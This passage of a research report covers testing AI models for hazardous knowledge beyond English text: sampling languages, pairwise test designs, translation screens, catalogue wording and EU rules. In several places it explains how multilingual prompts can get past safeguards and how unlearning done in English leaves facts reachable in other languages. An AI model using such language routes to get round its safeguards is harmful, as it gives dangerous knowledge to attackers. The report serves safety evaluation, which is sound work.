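Ten clean results are also weak evidence that the rest are clean. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 43 of the 174 pairs could have gaps. All these figures assume that a test always finds a gap that exists. If it succeeds only 80% of the time, the chance of finding nothing rises from 35% to 44%.

A purely random sample can also be lopsided. Only 27 of the 174 pairs are high-resource, so ten random picks would miss all of them about 18% of the time. That would be a serious omission, since Skow and colleagues often found the most remaining knowledge in languages such as Russian. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping languages, for example by script and resource level, and choosing at random within each group.

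There is good evidence that model performance differs between these groups. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Script, language family, resource level and distance from English together explained 79% of the variation between languages on knowledge tests and 92% on reasoning tests. The models also tended to do badly in the same languages. Testing a few languages from each group should therefore give a fair picture of general ability in the rest of the group.

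These features cannot replace testing a particular language, though. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that individual models typically scored about five points higher or lower in a language than predicted from these features and the other measured factors. They suspect the cause is differences in training data, which developers rarely disclose.

*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) offers a more formal way to choose a varied set of languages. It uses grammatical and other features to calculate the distance between every two languages, then uses an algorithm to pick languages that are far apart. This avoids samples of similar languages, such as Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. But distance alone doesn't reflect who might misuse a model or where technical literature exists.

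Risk-based selection focuses testing on the languages where a gap would matter most. An evaluator might choose Russian because of its scientific literature, or a language in which a known group operates. This approach depends on guesses about attackers. Someone who speaks only English can also translate a question into Korean and translate the answer back, so the languages attackers speak are an incomplete guide to the languages they could use. Because the evaluator did not choose the languages at random, clean results can't be used to estimate how many gaps remain elsewhere.

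### Adaptive selection

Adaptive selection uses early results to decide what to test next. If a model unexpectedly answers several questions in Hindi that it missed in English, the evaluator might add more Hindi questions and then try Marathi, which uses the same script. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on efficient evaluation, many of them on adaptive methods. Some of these methods choose the most informative next question, while others decide when the result is precise enough to stop.

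Ling and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than 20% of the items in several popular benchmarks can give nearly the same result as the full set. But they found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark, and simple random sampling can still compete with complex methods, especially when a new model is very different from earlier ones. Adaptive testing also takes longer because each round can't start until the last one finishes, and two models may answer different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

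Most of these methods estimate an average score, which is a different task from finding a rare gap. For example, the method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimated scores more accurately than uniform random sampling on four benchmarks, with a budget of 70 labelled answers. It builds on Neyman allocation, a classic statistical rule that takes more samples where results vary more. If a model gets about 50% of the questions right in one language and 95% in another, and both languages count equally, the rule would put about 70 of every 100 questions in the first. That gives a more accurate estimate of the average, but it would be a mistake if the evaluator's main worry were a few dangerous answers in the second language.

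### Covering every pair

Evaluators can use fewer model runs by testing every pair of factors instead of every combination. This table shows a design for three languages, with one elicitation method in each cell.

| | Prose | Notation | Images | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Direct | Examples | Reasoning | Direct |
| Korean | Examples | Reasoning | Direct | Examples |
| Swahili | Reasoning | Direct | Examples | Reasoning |

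In a pairwise design, every language appears with every format and every elicitation method, and every format appears with every method. With three languages, this takes 12 combinations instead of the 36 in a full design. With 20 languages, it takes 80 instead of 240. Adding a fourth factor with three settings, such as reasoning effort, would raise the full design to 720 combinations, but 80 would still cover every pair.

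Engineers call such a design a covering array and have long used it to test software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures. Testing every pair can still miss failures that appear only when three or more conditions occur together. For example, an evaluator using the table would miss a gap that appears only for Korean image questions with worked examples.

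In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) compared this approach with others on harmless questions about photographs. They altered the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so pairing an image change with a question change gave 400 combinations per question. Among the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly after each change on its own, 26% to 29% were answered wrongly after at least one combination. The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, so an average score would hardly have shown the problem.

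The table shows how many of these questions each rule found with 25 tests per question.

| Rule for choosing tests | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Every pair of factors | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models | 80 | 80 |

Covering every pair worked better than random selection, and testing the most severe changes first worked better still. The best rule started with the combinations that had most often caused failures in three other models. Collecting those models' results took hundreds of thousands of queries, so this rule makes the most sense for a developer that already has results from earlier models.

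Wan and Wang were looking for unexpected failures, whereas evaluators cataloguing capabilities need to find unexpected correct answers. The testing order that works for blurred photographs may also be of little use for languages. Still, their result is a reason to keep detailed records of how each model performs by language and format, because those records could guide tests of the next model.

### Screening with harmless questions

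Measuring how well a model translates each language is a cheap screen that can help an evaluator decide where to use scarce specialists. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, compared translation quality with scores on nine benchmarks for 14 models. For Phi-4, a mid-sized model they examined closely, the median correlation between benchmark scores and the best measure of translation quality was 0.91. Translation data exist for about 200 languages, so this screen can cover far more of them than most tests of knowledge.

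The correlation was weaker for tests that may be closer to specialist knowledge. Phi-4's median correlation across the translation measures was 0.72 for mathematics and 0.62 for INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge. Some correlations also came from very few languages. Issaka and colleagues therefore recommend translation as a first screen, followed by targeted tests. A translation test can show that a model is probably too weak in a language to answer technical questions in it, but not which facts the model knows.

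A second screen can use harmless questions from the same field. If the model repeatedly gets many of them right in another language but wrong in English, specialist testing in that language is worthwhile.

Of the 174 pairs, 17 have a gap. Suppose the screen selects 40 pairs, including 12 of the 17. If the evaluator tests ten of those 40 at random, the chance of missing every gap falls from 35% to less than 2%. If the screen had selected its 40 at random, the chance would still be 35%. Because the screen leaves out five pairs with gaps, the evaluator should also test a few pairs outside the 40.

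*Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) provides a benchmark for systems that predict a model's score in a language from incomplete published evidence. Such predictions could help evaluators decide which languages to test first, but evaluators should not record a predicted score as a test result.

### People, secrecy and cost

The shortage of specialists who know both the language and the field limits coverage more than computing power does, and the Frontier Model Forum calls for investment in training them. It gives no cost figures, but the time needed can be roughly estimated. If two specialists each spend ten minutes checking a translated question, 200 questions take about 67 hours of specialist time. Twenty languages would take more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work for one person, before anyone graded a free-form answer.

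A design that covers every pair reduces the number of model runs and answers to grade, but it does not reduce translation work, because every language still appears in every format. To reduce that work, an evaluator has to choose fewer languages, formats or questions.

Secrecy also makes it harder to test in more languages, because private questions can contain details that would help an attacker, and each extra language may expose them to more people and companies. The forum warns about translators, online translation services and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted for such material. A developer can reduce exposure by running translation software on its own secure computers and giving each specialist only the questions they need. It can also use public WMDP questions in most languages and translate private ones only into languages for which it has approved specialists.

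Export controls can rule out some of the people best qualified to help. The forum names two sets of US rules that may restrict who can see technical material, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. Under both, showing controlled information to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. For example, a Korean virologist might be the ideal reviewer for a Korean question but need a licence to read it. Developers should get legal advice before they send out any questions, because they can't undo a disclosure.

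### A plan for a small team

Suppose a team of three has 500 hours of outside specialists' time to test a model's biology knowledge. The figures in this plan are invented to show how the choices fit together.

1. The team writes down its selection rule and what it will count as a gap. For example, the model must get an item right in most runs in another language and wrong in most of an equal number of runs in English.
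2. It screens 40 languages with 100 harmless biology questions each. The set includes as many scripts as possible and all three resource levels. Machine translation is good enough here because the results only guide the next choice.
3. It chooses six languages for full testing: two for their risk, the two with the most promising screening results, and two at random from the other 36.
4. It prepares 100 prose questions and 100 image questions in each of the six languages, and two specialists check every translation. Notation and code change little in translation, so the team tests those formats mainly in English.
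5. It runs the multiple-choice questions in every combination of language, format and elicitation method. A program marks the answers, so there is little reason to leave any out.
6. It removes the answer options from 20 questions per format for a free-form test. Because people have to grade these answers, the team uses a design that covers every pair with 18 combinations instead of 36.
7. It repeats any apparent gap with fresh runs, and specialists look again at the translation. With dozens of comparisons, a few will look unusual by chance.

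| Work for specialists | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking translations | 1,200 questions × 2 people × 10 minutes | 400 |
| Grading free-form answers | 360 answers × 2 people × 5 minutes | 60 |
| Investigating apparent gaps | Reserve | 40 |

The two random languages are a weak check on the team's judgement. If four of the 36 languages left after the first choices had gaps, two random picks would miss all four about 79% of the time. With more money, the team could add random languages before adding more questions in the six it already has. On a smaller budget, it could drop the image questions in some languages and record which ones.

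For the next model, the team can reuse the checked translations if they have stayed private. It can start with the combinations of language and format where it found gaps last time, and use most of the specialists' hours for new languages.

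## What an English-only catalogue of capabilities can claim

A developer that tests for hazardous knowledge only with English text can defend that choice as follows:

1. Most technical literature on hazardous subjects is in English, so models learn most of what they know about these subjects in English.
2. Models answer best in English.
3. An English score therefore comes close to the most a model can show in any channel.

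The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a model can give in English nearly every fact it can give in another language or modality. A model can do worse in Russian than in English overall and still answer some items only in Russian.

### How well the premises hold

English probably dominates the technical literature, but it is hard to say by how much. The Frontier Model Forum argues that relevant knowledge is spread across other languages but gives no figure. Even if the English share were very high, an English-only catalogue could have gaps, because a catalogue covers particular facts and a few of them may appear only in Russian or Chinese sources.

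There is better evidence that models answer best in English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) links this to training data that comes mostly from Western sources. It cites a test in 83 languages, in which models did much worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. If technical knowledge follows the same pattern, models may have learned little of what people recorded only in other languages, in which case an English test would miss little.

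The argument is strongest for textbook facts and for models that have not been altered to remove knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed so few English questions on Global MMLU that asking in other languages could add little. Diskind and colleagues found that repeating questions in English revealed almost as much widely documented knowledge as asking in many languages. The argument is weaker for facts recorded mainly in another language, such as those tested by Hupkes and Bogoychev's questions about local subjects.

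Safety training can also lower the English score more than scores in other languages if a model has learned to refuse mainly in English. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a safety score of 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of 0.49 in the other three. Other models show no difference, and some have been least safe in English. Developers can largely avoid the problem by testing a version of the model without safeguards.

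They can't switch off unlearning in the same way. When Skow and colleagues taught models facts in six languages and removed them in English, the models kept most of their access to those facts in the other five. An English score taken after unlearning in English is therefore a poor guide to what the model can still produce, yet this is when a developer most wants to claim that the knowledge is gone.

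Some knowledge cannot be put into prose, such as how to spot a problem in a photograph of a cell culture or read a molecule's structure from a SMILES string. A developer that tests only with prose could miss this knowledge even if it tests in every language.

### Wording for knowledge that is present, absent or untested

A high English score shows that a model has the knowledge, unless it memorised the test, but a low score does not show that the model lacks it. Because results depend heavily on the examples and prompts an evaluator chooses, Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

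A low score is still evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and the evidence is stronger the more often a model that holds a fact would give it in English. The following calculation uses invented numbers and ignores lucky guesses. Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model holds a certain fact. The last row assumes that a model can give in Russian half of the facts it holds but can't give in English.

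| | Unaltered model | Model after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct English answer if the model holds the fact | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that it holds the fact after it fails in English | 9% | 38% |
| Chance that it holds the fact after it also fails in Russian | 5% | 23% |

The same wrong answer in English is nearly conclusive for the unaltered model but inconclusive for the unlearned one. Testing in Russian is also more useful for the unlearned model, since it lowers the chance by 15 percentage points, compared with four for the unaltered model.

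Catalogue entries should reflect this difference. The table uses lace knitting as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject.

| Situation | Wording that claims too much | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Present: the model answered 85 of 100 English questions | "Knows 85% of lace knitting" | "Answered 85 of 100 English text questions correctly. It may be able to answer more in other channels." |
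| Absent after unlearning: the score fell from 85 to 6 | "Knowledge of lace knitting removed" | "Answered 6 of 100 English text questions after unlearning in English, down from 85. Other languages, charts and photographs not tested." |
| Never tested | "No knowledge of lace knitting found" | "Not tested. Knowledge unknown." |

An entry recording that the model has certain knowledge needs the least qualification, but it covers only what the model can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes capability from propensity, which is how likely a system is to use an ability harmfully. Separate refusal tests measure whether the model would answer a malicious user.

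"Unknown" is a better table entry for an untested subject than "no knowledge found", which is literally true but misleading because it implies that someone tested the subject. It would also be a mistake to treat every gap as a hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists.

Developers can act on an uncertain catalogue entry. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

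### What an entry should record

Every entry needs a model version, a date and the method used to elicit the model's abilities, because a result describes one model tested in one way at one time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work on AI agent tasks by the evaluation group METR, which found that changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version.

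The entry should name the channels tested, even if the only one is English text, and the main ones left out.

Evaluations should report results separately for each channel, since an average can hide the most important one. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with older scores for harmless responses in ten languages. The open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. PaLM-2 had a lower average than ChatGPT (82.2 against 85.6), but its lowest score was higher (70.1 against 62.6). The weakest language deserves the most attention when measuring safety, while the key figure for knowledge is the number of items the model gets right in at least one channel.

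Here is a completed entry for an invented model. The evaluator wrote each fact as a question in all four channels and chose Estonian because Estonia has its own tradition of lace knitting.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Lace knitting: 100 facts about stitches, patterns and repairs |
| Model | Example-1, November 2026 release, version without safeguards |
| Test dates | 16–20 November 2026 |
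| Method | Short written answers; five runs per question, with at least three correct to pass; worked examples, maximum reasoning effort, no tools |
| Channels tested | English text; Estonian text; pattern charts with English questions; photographs with English questions |
| Channels not tested | All other languages, including Japanese; charts and photographs with Estonian questions; questions and answers in different languages; audio and video |
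| Best result over channels | 78 of 100 facts correct in at least one channel |
| Conclusion | The model can give at least 78 of these facts. It did not give the other 22 reliably in the channels tested. |

| Channel | Correct | Refused | Wrong, blank or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Estonian text | 48 | 4 | 48 |
| Pattern charts | 55 | 0 | 45 |
| Photographs | 37 | 2 | 61 |

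English text has the highest score of the four channels, as we would expect from the argument for English-only testing. But the model gave 16 facts in the other three channels that it did not give in English text. The average of the four scores, about 51, would be a worse summary than the English score alone.

The separate column for refusals shows that the Estonian score might rise to 52. Someone removed the model's safeguards and may have checked the result only in English.

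An entry on a hazardous subject would also need the details that the Frontier Model Forum proposes for datasheets, including the threat model, the baseline for measuring uplift, cultural assumptions and rules for handling the test material. But publishing the full entry could be unwise. If unlearning worked in English but failed in Estonian, an attacker could see from the results which language to use. A developer could instead publish the number of channels tested and the overall conclusion, and give the breakdown to regulators and trusted evaluators.

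### What official texts require

None of the three main official texts explicitly requires hazard tests in languages other than English. One of them, the European Union's code of practice, does require companies that sign it to test every relevant modality.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments come closest to addressing language directly. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon announced them at a summit in India on 19 February 2026, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. In one of the two commitments, the companies agree to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures. They remain free to choose their tools and methods, as IANS reported in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The stated aim is to make AI work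 better for more people, and the IANS report does not mention tests of hazardous knowledge.

The commitments are also voluntary. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome them as a major step but worry that they could become a box-checking exercise. They point out that many multilingual tests do not cover the field in which people will use a model. A company could therefore keep its promise with a general test in Tagalog and never ask a biology question in that language. The commitments encourage multilingual testing, but each company can decide whether to apply them to weapons-related knowledge.

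The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benchmarks are heavily skewed towards English and warns that failing to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low. Both points support broader testing, but the report makes no policy recommendations and leaves the decision to governments and companies.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a separate research agenda, is no more specific on this point. Its summary of priorities for biological and chemical security includes uplift studies and tests of whether someone can retrain unlearned knowledge back into a model, but not tests of whether the knowledge survives in another language.

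The EU's code has more legal weight. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act apply either way. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the act, though the code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

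The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to run evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". If a model can read images, and photographs are relevant to a biological threat, text questions alone would probably not meet this requirement.

The code's rules on evaluations do not mention languages, but two of them could still apply. Signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and they must draw out its abilities at least as well as the attackers in their own risk scenarios could. An attacker who speaks Russian or uses a translator can ask questions in Russian. A developer whose scenarios include such an attacker would struggle to justify testing only in English. This is an interpretation, however, and the code's examples of suitable methods, such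 as fine-tuning and better prompts, do not include changing the language.

Other rules cover parts of the entry proposed above. Evaluation teams must have enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a capability estimate. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, signatories must explain how they elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials could therefore see which language a developer used even if the report didn't name it.

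An English-only score can also reduce the scrutiny a model receives. Signatories do not need outside evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the assessed one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A model that underwent unlearning in English could easily meet that condition on English tests. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased, so evidence that the knowledge survives in other languages could count against the exemption.

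The EU could have gone further. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) proposed mandatory reports on how well models perform in the EU's 24 official languages and whether people can get around their safeguards in any language. They noted that English is the first language of less than 3% of the EU's population.

### The objection about expert time

Broader testing requires bilingual specialists, who are in short supply. If a model already scores 90% in English, having them check translations might add a few facts without changing any decision. They could instead help run an uplift study, which would reveal more about real danger.

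This objection is largely right for a high-scoring model. The developer already knows the model has the hazardous knowledge and should usually spend its experts' time elsewhere. The case for broader testing is much stronger when a low English score is the reason for releasing a model or relaxing its safeguards, especially after unlearning.

Even then, experts do not have to check everything, because a first search across many languages can be cheap. Kanepajs and colleagues gave five leading models 200 machine-translated prompts in each of 24 languages, and the 24,000 responses cost about $135. Their test measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct.

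Such a search produces false leads. The researchers examined 19 harmful prompts that models had accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless. Specialists therefore still have to confirm its findings, but they can concentrate on the questions where a model did better in another language than in English.

A team with no specialists available can still list the languages and modalities it did not test. This takes a few minutes and prevents readers from mistaking a low English score for proof that the model lacks the knowledge.
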